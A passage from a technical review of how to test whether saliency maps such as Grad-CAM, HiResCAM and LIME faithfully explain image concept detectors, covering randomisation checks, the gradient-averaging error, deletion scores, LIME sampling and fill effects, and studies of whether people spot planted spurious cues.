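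Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however many layers of weights Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls these two methods "essentially edge detectors". An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any network. This is a further reason not to treat crisp bars in a Guided Grad-CAM picture as evidence about the concept detector.

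The results also bear on the bird maps that Margeloiu and colleagues drew with Integrated Gradients. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, and the shape of a junco was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture itself appears in the map. This may partly explain why the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird.

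Grad-CAM's passing result depends partly on the similarity measure. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This is probably because a heatmap enlarged from a coarse grid is nearly uniform within any small patch, and SSIM rates two uniform patches as similar.

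Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. Suppose a method computed a correct map and then flipped it from left to right. The flipped map would change with the weights as much as the correct one, so the method would pass even though it marked the wrong side of the photograph.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Failing the test is not conclusive either, because the maps for a trained and a random network can look alike even if the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture from the digit collection contains only a digit. A random network still responds to the strokes, so its map may mark the digit, as would a correct map for a trained network.

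They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one responds to. In one task, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77 per cent accuracy. In their example, the guided backpropagation map for this network marked only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and one not trained on the task marked both objects.

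Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps rather than measurements, and they didn't test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. Their result may still explain why Guided Grad-CAM exposed the faulty icosphere detector in the experiment by Heidemann and colleagues. Those images contained several shapes, so a map had to highlight one shape rather than the others. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that a carefully designed randomisation test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

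Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomised. A map of random noise, generated anew for each network, would get an excellent score although it explains nothing. The ranking therefore favours methods with noisy maps.

Part of a correct map should also stay the same when only the upper layers are random. Write the score as

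g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their training, and g for the randomised layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to some patch of the image, the score can't depend on that patch whatever g is. A faithful map leaves the patch blank before and after. The main comparisons in the paper leave out Grad-CAM, but the argument applies to it directly. As long as only the layers above the last feature maps are random, Grad-CAM adds up the same feature maps with different weights, and a cell where none of them is active stays at zero.

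Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are randomized. A theorem in the paper considers two sets of activations of the same size, one at least ten times as strong as the other. If random weights give the strong set a positive contribution to a unit, the weak set's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues accept that maps should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether they do.

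For a concept classifier attached to a trained network, a smaller version of the test is more useful, because randomising the whole network would destroy the features that all the concepts share. One can keep the network, shuffle the "striped wing" labels, retrain the classifier and compare the two Grad-CAM maps. If both maps highlight the wing, the original map is poor evidence that the original classifier learned stripes, because the network's features may be most active there whatever the labels. If the maps differ, the original map depends on what the classifier learned, but it could still highlight the wrong cells.

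Transformers need their own tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to a transformer designed to produce its own maps. After randomisation, the maps had a low rank correlation with the originals, although another correlation measure showed more similarity. This result is encouraging for that design, but it can't be applied to Grad-CAM. On a standard transformer, Grad-CAM can produce well over a hundred different maps for one photograph, and a pass for one version would not cover the others.

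### The averaging error

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace one kind of misplaced heat to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the grid. Suppose a layer has one feature map with four cells, and a linear detector has a separate weight for each cell and no bias. The activations and gradients are

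A = [[4, 1], [0, 0]] and ∂y/∂A = [[0, 4], [0, 0]]

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 4 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, all of it from the top right cell. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number. The resulting map, [[4, 1], [0, 0]], peaks at the top left, which contributes nothing to the score. Grad-CAM can scale a feature map or reverse its sign, but it can't weight some cells in that map more than others.

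HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives [[0, 4], [0, 0]], so the heatmap is nonzero only at the top right. As with Grad-CAM, the software usually applies a ReLU and rescales the result for display.

Draelos and Carin prove that this map is correct for a convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, when computed at the last convolutional layer. The gradient at each cell is then the weight the network applies to that cell, so the cells of the map add up to the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM gives the same picture if the network averages each feature map before the final layer, as ResNets and DenseNets do. They offer no guarantee for other convolutional networks, such as those with several fully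 connected layers.

HiResCAM can leave an important cell of such a network blank, because a cell can have a zero gradient and still matter, as the input does in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable network.

Draelos and Carin write that HiResCAM highlights the locations in the image that raise the score, but the guarantee applies only to cells of the feature map, not to image pixels. As with Grad-CAM, a highlighted cell over a branch may be responding to the nearby wing.

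### Better-looking maps that are less accurate

To measure the averaging error, Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and gave each a single fully connected layer. HiResCAM is exact over the cells of these networks, so they used its maps as the standard. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and this standard ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the object classes and the two networks. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition, so this comparison doesn't test its accuracy, which only the proof supports.

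Grad-CAM's maps were less accurate than HiResCAM's but matched the objects slightly better. Overall IoU was 31.8 per cent for Grad-CAM and 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4 and 28.9 per cent on the DenseNet. Each comparison used the same classifier and images, so the classifiers can't explain the difference. This is unusually clear evidence that localisation is a poor guide to faithfulness, because the correct division of the score over the cells is known.

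Crowd workers had the same preference when Draelos and Carin showed them the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers answering each question. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they found Grad-CAM more focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. Someone who chose between the methods by eye would usually have picked Grad-CAM, which misrepresented the network.

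In a few examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM instead made the detector look worse than it was. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a detector that was using the right organ.

Averaging the gradients can also leave Grad-CAM with no map at all. In *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, Dalena, Scagni and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify sinus scans. In 29 of the 30 scans used to compare methods, positive and negative gradients cancelled and Grad-CAM gave no usable map. HiResCAM gave a usable map for all 155 test scans, where "usable" meant only that the values were finite and the map was not blank.

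Of those 155 maps, 38 peaked outside the patient. This happened in 19 of the 31 patients with nasal polyps but in 3 of the 79 controls. Dalena and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the field of view or other traces of how the scans were taken. The difference between the groups makes this plausible, but the maps can't confirm it.

The researchers' network has two fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover it. Each cell of the last convolutional layer also depends on a block up to 58 voxels wide in a scan 150 voxels wide, according to the receptive-field formula and assuming the pooling windows don't overlap. A highlighted cell in the air beside the head may therefore be responding to tissue inside the head. The researchers recommend tests on scans with matched fields of view, which would examine the network directly.

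For a map of one concept score, the choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM depends on how the detector uses the feature maps. If it averages them first, as many concept classifiers do, the two methods give the same map. If it has a separate weight for every cell, HiResCAM gives each cell's exact contribution and Grad-CAM may not. A simple check is to add up the map's cells before the ReLU and compare the total with the score minus the bias. In the four-cell example, the HiResCAM map adds up to 4, which equals the score, while the Grad-CAM map adds up to 5. A mismatch shows that the map doesn't divide the score among the cells, though a matching total doesn't prove that the map highlights the right ones.

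### Heat on a region the network cannot use

HiResCAM's proof provides a standard for checking heatmaps from one kind of network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide one for another kind, using the VGG-like network described earlier. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower rows of cells to the fully connected layers, so the network's output can't depend on the bottom 54 rows of pixels. Any heat on those rows is wrong, whatever the network learned.

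The network was still a realistic classifier. After training on ImageNet, it classified 66.5 per cent of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network with no weights blocked.

Grad-CAM can mark the blocked region because it computes a feature map's weight from gradients in the upper rows, then applies that weight to activations in the lower rows too. If the same feature is active in both places, the heatmap highlights both.

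Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a pooling step and one linear layer, in which the weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. The remaining weights are random, with standard deviation τ. For a cell (i, j) of the h × w feature maps, the average heat over all random choices of the weights is at least

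((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

where h′ × w′ is the size of the grid after pooling and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch that the cell sees. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the half that the network ignores. The theorem concerns an average over untrained networks, so the experiments on the trained VGG carry more weight.

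For those experiments, the researchers made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the blocked region and another of the same kind above it. They made one set by joining photographs and the other with an image generator. The measure below treats the map's values as a vector and gives the length of the part in the blocked region as a percentage of the length of the whole. It should be zero. A map with the same positive value everywhere would score 49, because the blocked region is 24 per cent of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

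| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the network's score when that map masks the image, and Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the score falls when the map is removed. They did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, since they also apply a single weight to each whole map. The figures probably overstate how often the methods fail this way in ordinary photographs, because the researchers deliberately put a second animal in the blocked region.

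HiResCAM was certain to score zero because the gradients at the blocked cells are zero. Its maps were blank over the lower 61 per cent of each image, but only the lowest 24 per cent had no influence on the output. The pixels in between can affect the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up, so a blank area in a HiResCAM map does not prove that the pixels there had no influence.

A detector that averages its feature maps can't have this fault, because it gives a feature the same weight in every cell. The fault matters for detectors with several fully connected layers or with position-specific weights. For example, an effusion detector might use only the bases of the lungs, where fluid usually collects in an upright patient. If the feature it uses there is also active near the top of the chest, Grad-CAM can mark both areas. Covering the upper area and recomputing the "pleural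 effusion" score would show whether that area affected the score.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Covering regions of the image one after another is a test that works on any detector. To compute a deletion score, the software removes pixels in order from the highest heatmap value to the lowest, records the output at each step and takes the area under the output curve. If the map is good, the output falls quickly, so a lower area is better. An insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The output should then rise quickly, so a higher area is better.

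The three-patch detector from the earlier LIME example gives a score of 0.05, plus 0.60 if the wing is visible and 0.25 if the background is visible. Suppose one map ranks the patches wing, background, head, and another ranks them head, background, wing.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, background, head | 0.90, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.675 |
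| Head, background, wing | 0.90, 0.90, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.275 |

The correct ranking scores better on both areas, but the areas depend only on the order of the patches. A map that shows the background as almost equal to the wing therefore scores as well as one that shows it at less than half the wing's strength.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned of a known fault in these scores, which is that partly deleted images are unlike the training data. A "striped wing" score may fall even if the deleted pixels contained no evidence for stripes. Binder and colleagues add that different ways of altering a region give different measurements. What replaces the deleted pixels can therefore affect which map scores best.

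To make the altered image less unnatural, Binder and colleagues replaced regions with a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps its colours but removes texture. For a stripe detector, this means that blurring a region tests mainly for texture. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out random rectangles during training so that the network would be used to missing patches. This changes the detector, so it doesn't help to check one already in use.

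A more drastic remedy is to remove the pixels with the highest heatmap values from all the training images and train a new classifier. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used this test, called remove-and-retrain, on methods that learn which parts of an image to mask. The new classifier has seen altered images in training, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but its accuracy measures what can be learned from the remaining pixels, not what the original detector used. If the original "leg colour" detector relied on the leg, a new one trained without the leg pixels could learn to infer the label from the bird's head, and its accuracy might hardly fall.

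Deletion tests can also contradict the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that guided backpropagation was substantially better than plain gradients at identifying regions whose blurring lowered the output, even though guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test and plain gradients pass it. A map that barely depends on what a particular network learned can still rank regions usefully, because objects have edges and networks often use objects.

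Even two scores based on deletion can disagree. Wilfling and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with smaller networks, most of which were trained on its outputs. The ResNet-50's maps looked more faithful than the smaller networks' maps on one measure of how the output changed as pixels were removed, but did poorly on another. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM got very similar results throughout, but this is little evidence about the averaging error. Both kinds of network average their feature maps before the final layers, so the two methods should produce the same maps at the last convolutional layer.

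A deletion test for one concept has to record that concept's score rather than the probability of the bird's species. It should also leave out images in which the detector did not find the concept. If the "striped wing" score starts at 0.02, the area under the deletion curve will probably be small, which would make any map seem excellent. For the remaining images, deleting random regions of the same size gives a baseline. If the score falls just as fast with random regions, the map has not identified the evidence the detector used.

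## Tests of whether LIME follows the model

Unlike Grad-CAM, LIME changes the photograph and records the detector's score, so it can't mark a region just because a feature map is active there. Its weights can still misrepresent the detector, because they depend on which masks LIME randomly samples, how it divides the photograph into patches and what it replaces the hidden patches with. A weighted sum of the patches also may not fit the detector's scores.

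### Different patches on different runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same photograph use different masked copies and can select different patches. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same input and counted how often it selected each feature. They attribute the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to the random draw, to settings such as how close the samples lie to the input, and to differences between inputs. A model can look sensible in the explanation for one input and arbitrary in the explanation for another.

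The tests used tables and text rather than images. In one, a decision tree divided artificial data into six regions, and three of the eight features determined the label within each region. LIME then selected three features per input to explain a random forest trained on the data. In some regions, it mostly chose the features that separate the regions, even though other features determined the label inside them. Sampling ten times closer to the input recovered the local features in the one region where this was tried. Part of the mismatch could come from the forest, which may not have learned the rule exactly. For images, the equivalent of closer sampling is to cover fewer patches in each copy than the default half.

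They also judged LIME's explanations of a model that predicts reoffending to be trustworthy, partly because the selected features varied little between runs. Agreement between runs shows that the sampling error is small, but LIME can select the same wrong features every time.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, used LIME to explain a ResNet-18's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds for each. They compared the top 20 patches from different runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches two lists share by the number that appear in either. Even with more than 2,000 copies per run, the index was only about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches.

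They attribute this to the closeness weight, which in their formula is exp(−m/σ²) for a copy with m covered patches. With σ = 0.25, a copy with 10 of 20 patches covered has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with one patch covered has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Almost no copy then influences the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. The public code uses cosine distance instead, which gives a half-covered copy a weight of 0.50. This shrinkage therefore shouldn't affect a default run, and the figure of 0.4 may not apply to one.

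*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) did use LIME's default settings, on 100 ImageNet photographs and Inception v3. Across ten runs per photograph, the rankings of the ten most important patches had an average Kendall's W of 0.889, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. The measure makes LIME look more consistent than the Jaccard index does, because it includes only the patches with the largest average weights, which are the easiest to rank. Patches further down the list may still change order between runs.

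As a remedy, Tan and colleagues build closeness to the original photograph into the random draw. Each patch stays visible with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)), and all copies count equally. They report stable lists from only 200 to 400 copies, but a list can be stable without being informative. At σ = 0.25, the formula covers a patch about once in nine million draws, so all 400 copies would almost certainly be identical to the original. The list would then be the same every time and contain no information about the detector. At σ = 1, the formula covers 27 per cent of the patches, so the copies differ and LIME can compare the detector's output across them.

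No single number of copies is enough for every photograph. Ordinary regression theory gives a rough guide. If the copies count about equally, the standard error of a patch's weight is

2s / √n

where n is the number of copies and s is the standard deviation of the part of the score that the surrogate fails to predict. With s = 0.2 and the default 1,000 copies, the error is about 0.013, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 6,400 copies. A checker can also repeat the run with several seeds and report the spread of each weight. A default run took Lindl and colleagues 4.4 seconds on a recent graphics card, so ten runs take less than a minute.

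### The value that the weights approach

As the number of copies grows, LIME's weights settle on a limit. Garreau and Mardaoui derived it for any detector whose scores are bounded, leaving out the ridge penalty, which has little effect when there are far more copies than patches. The limiting weight of patch j is

βⱼ = (1/c) · [σ₁ E(πf) + σ₂ E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E(πzₖf)]

Here E is the average over all random masks, f is the concept score of the masked copy, π is the copy's closeness weight, and zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if not. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of patches and the kernel width. The formula compares the scores of copies that show patch j with the scores of all copies, and corrects for the other visible patches.

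As the kernel gets wider, c approaches 1/4, σ₁ approaches −1/2, σ₂ approaches 1 and σ₃ approaches 0. The formula then reduces to

βⱼ = 2 · (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

which is the difference described earlier between the average scores with the patch visible and with it covered. Extra copies bring LIME closer to this number. They can't correct the number if it describes the detector badly.

The theory also gives a number of copies that is guaranteed to be enough, but this guarantee has no practical use at the default settings. That number grows in proportion to d⁷e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. For 100 patches and a width of 0.25, the expression is about 6 × 10⁴¹. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when there are many patches or the kernel is narrow.

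The limit is most informative for simple detectors. For one that requires a fixed shape, the formula gives the weights described earlier. For a linear detector, which multiplies each pixel value ξᵤ by a coefficient λᵤ and adds up the results, the weight of a patch is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (ξᵤ − fillᵤ)

summed over the pixels of that patch. The kernel width drops out completely, but the fill value does not.

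By this formula, LIME can give stripes zero weight even when the detector's score depends on them. Suppose that four neighbouring bars on a wing have brightness 1, 0, 1 and 0, and that a stripe detector has coefficients 1, −1, 1 and −1, so its score is 2. If all four bars lie in one patch, the default fill is their average, 0.5, and the patch correctly gets a weight of 2. If each bar has its own patch, the average colour of each patch is the colour it already has, so covering it changes nothing. All four weights are then zero, although the whole score comes from the bars. Black fill would give each light bar a weight of 1.

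For deep networks, the formula still holds but is hard to interpret. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, the pixel-level method of Sundararajan and colleagues, after summing its values within each patch. On small pictures and a network with one hidden layer, the two methods' top five patches had a Jaccard index of 0.99. On ImageNet photographs, the index was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception v3. Random lists would score about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but they agree least on the most complex networks.

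### Where LIME cuts the patches

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared many combinations of settings for explanations based on masking. How they segmented the image significantly affected the results, but the formula for turning scores into weights had little effect. Their baseline was RISE, a method related to LIME that also masks images at random.

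Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran a similar comparison with LIME itself. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents by type and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. SLIC, like Quickshift, divides an image by grouping similar pixels. The alternatives divided it using boxes around printed text, a regular grid or both. Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

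| Patches | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background patch | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement fell as the number of patches rose, because LIME then had to estimate more weights from the same copies. R² is a less reliable guide. The text boxes with one background patch had the best R² but the worst deletion score and a very poor insertion score. One large patch that strongly affects the score can produce a good fit even if the ranking of the other patches isn't useful.

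The clearest practical difference between text boxes and SLIC was in how LIME ranked a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that correlates with their type, and earlier studies found that classifiers lose accuracy when the code is obscured. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with its surroundings or split it up.

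Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents based on the text-box result, which favours that method, and they didn't mask the codes in those documents to confirm that the classifier used them. Still, a user who looked at the default five SLIC patches would have missed a likely shortcut in two-thirds of the cases.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's segmentation with Segment Anything, a model trained to outline objects, so that the patches would follow the edges of objects. They compared it with four older methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the selected patches changed the prediction in 72 photographs, against 33 to 44 with the older methods. Keeping only the selected patches preserved the prediction in 77, though one older method reached 79. The new explanations were also somewhat larger (0.17 on the paper's measure of size, against 0.12 to 0.15),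 so removing them removed more of the picture.

The photographs in this test had only about 21 patches on average. Replacing ordinary LIME with Tan and colleagues' method or two other variants made little difference, probably because there is little sampling error to remove with so few patches. Crowd workers rated the learned segments 4.16 out of 5 on average, well above the others, but such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

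The learned segments may even be worse for a wing bar. Knab and colleagues discard any segment smaller than 500 pixels, about the area of a square 22 pixels wide, and give its pixels to the nearest remaining segment. At the first level, the whole bird may be one segment, so LIME can't separate the wing from the head. A second level splits important objects, but only into parts that the segmentation model recognises.

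### What LIME puts in the gaps

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so LIME has to fill the patches it covers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that the fill itself can affect the prediction. When they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 began to predict classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It often changed its prediction even when the squares hid unimportant regions. Its predictions had largely lost their connection to the subject once a quarter of the image was hidden, and LIME by default hides about half of the image in each copy it makes.

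They then ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The top patches for any two colours overlapped barely more than randomly selected patches would. Some variation is legitimate, since replacing a wing with black is a different change from replacing it with white. But someone checking whether the detector uses the wing needs an answer that doesn't depend on the fill colour.

Jain and colleagues also removed each explanation's top patches and counted how often the prediction changed. The ResNet-50's predictions changed about as often with its own explanations as with random ones or ones made for a different network. The test itself blacks out patches, so this result is as much evidence against the test as against the explanations.

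Vision transformers process an image as separate tokens, so the software can hide a patch by leaving out its tokens, without choosing a colour to replace it. With this method, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed a small transformer's predictions faster than removing patches ranked at random or by explanations made for other networks. The same approach could work for concept scores from CLIP's transformer encoders, but it requires access to the model's internals, which LIME otherwise doesn't need.

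After convolutional networks were retrained with half of each image hidden, their own explanations did better than random ones. As with remove-and-retrain, this result applies to the retrained model rather than the original detector.

These experiments used softmax classes, so a rising "crossword puzzle" score could lower the others. A concept with its own sigmoid may be less affected. But a detector for stripes or checks might respond to the edges of the covered patches, so covering part of the image could raise its score.

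A generative model can fill the gaps more naturally. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fill colours on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them. It did when an inpainting model called LaMa filled the gaps with plausible background. The evidence that the classifier used the plaster came from a gradient map, so this example needs a direct test of whether it did. Over 100 photographs, inpainting improved the average explanation score only slightly, from −1.625 to −1.816 (lower is better). Scores varied by more than 1 between photographs.

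Inpainting can also restore the evidence it should remove. In a photograph of rose hips, a thin rim of red remained around the covered area, and LaMa used it to paint the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by a few pixels solved this. A striped wing is harder to remove, because the visible patches around the covered patch may contain more stripes, and a good inpainting model will continue them. LIME would then give the covered patch a low weight even if the detector relied on it.

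### When either patch is enough

Even with ideal masks and unlimited copies, a sum can misdescribe a detector. Suppose a detector outputs 0.9 if the wing, the background or both are visible, and 0.1 if both are covered. The table compares this detector with one that needs both patches and one that adds their contributions. LIME fits its sum to all four combinations, weighted equally.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Contributions add up |
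|---|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wing only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Background only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LIME's weight for the wing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LIME's weight for the background | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intercept | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| R² | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

For the detector in the first column, the average score is 0.9 with the wing visible and 0.5 with it covered, so the wing's weight is the difference, 0.4. The same calculation gives the background's weight. The surrogate predicts 1.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 for the four copies, and is off by 0.2 on each. The squared errors add up to 0.16, and the squared differences from the average score of 0.7 add up to 0.48. R² is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.48, or 0.67.

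Covering the background leaves the score at 0.9, but a checker who saw two weights of 0.4 would probably expect it to fall to 0.5. The checker might then reject the detection as half dependent on the tree trunk, although the wing alone is enough for it. The danger is in other photographs, where the trunk alone would be enough for the detector to report a striped wing on a plain bird.

Reporting R² would show that the weights don't describe the detector exactly, but not why, because the first two detectors have the same R². A value of 0.67 might not even seem low, since every segmentation that Telnoff and colleagues tested had a lower average R². The error on the intact photograph is more specific, because the surrogate's prediction is too high (1.1) when either patch is enough and too low (0.7) when both are needed.

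Direct tests on three more images answer the question. The score stays at 0.9 when either the wing or the background is covered alone, but falls to 0.1 when both are covered. Either region is therefore enough to keep the score high, which covering them one at a time would not reveal.

The equal weights in this example suit a photograph with many other patches, because about half of every copy is then covered whether or not the wing and the background are. If the photograph had only these two patches, the default kernel would almost ignore the copy with both covered. LIME would then give each patch a weight close to zero, and the same detector would appear to use neither.

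### Small and texture-like concepts

For a small concept such as a single wing bar, the main concerns are segmentation and sampling. If the bar shares a patch with plain feathers, LIME cannot separate their effects, however many copies it uses. Drawing a patch around the bar by hand solves this problem. If the bar has its own patch but adds only 0.02 to the score, a standard error of 0.013 makes its weight hard to distinguish from zero. Using more copies solves this by reducing the standard error.

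For a texture, the fill value and repeated evidence matter more. The same stripes often run across many patches, and a few of them may be enough for the detector. Suppose that any one of m striped patches gives a score of 0.9 and that the score falls to 0.1 only when all of them are covered. Each patch then gets a weight of

0.8 / 2^(m−1)

With two striped patches, each has a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier example. With ten, each has a weight of only 0.0016, because only one copy in 1,024 has all ten covered. That is about the same as the sampling error in a default run, so the map could outline five patches of sky even though the detector depends entirely on the stripes. If the user merges the ten striped patches into one, the merged patch has a weight of 0.8.

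## Whether people find a hidden fault from the maps

A faithful map helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion about the detector. The original studies were encouraging. After seeing LIME's maps, most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study named snow as a cue the classifier might be using, and Grad-CAM's maps led researchers to suspect that a classifier for doctors and nurses relied on gender. But snow and faces were visible in the images and easy to name. Later studies planted less obvious cues and varied whether people knew what to look for.

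### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artificial cues. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class.

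To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched to the cue's class, they called the model spurious. A normal model's predictions switched less than 10 per cent of the time, whichever cue they added.

The study tested maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. It also tested TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, so the scores don't apply directly to either.

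The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Scores use the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
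| Spurious model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Someone who already suspects the tag can draw maps for the tag's class on tagged images and see the tag light up. This is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag, because the maps also partly matched the tag when the model did not rely on it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal models' maps matched the tag more closely (0.76) than the spurious models' maps did (0.71). Some of the similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both of the pictures being compared. A normal model may also respond weakly to the tag, which the researchers' check could have missed because it counted only changes in the predicted class.

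The comparison on untagged images represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and has no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. This is clear for guided backpropagation, because the two models' maps are very similar. The other methods' scores, from 0.35 to 0.39, count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. To use that difference, an inspector would need a normal model for comparison and know how much the maps of two normal models usually differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about unknown cues, but it too compares explanations of spurious and normal models, and a person checking one detector rarely has a normal version of it.

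Knowing about the blur did not help in finding the fault from the maps. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the spurious model's maps and the correct region ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. Even a map that marked the background perfectly would not show whether the model used the blur or something else there.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they supplied only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores for the spurious and normal models did not differ detectably.

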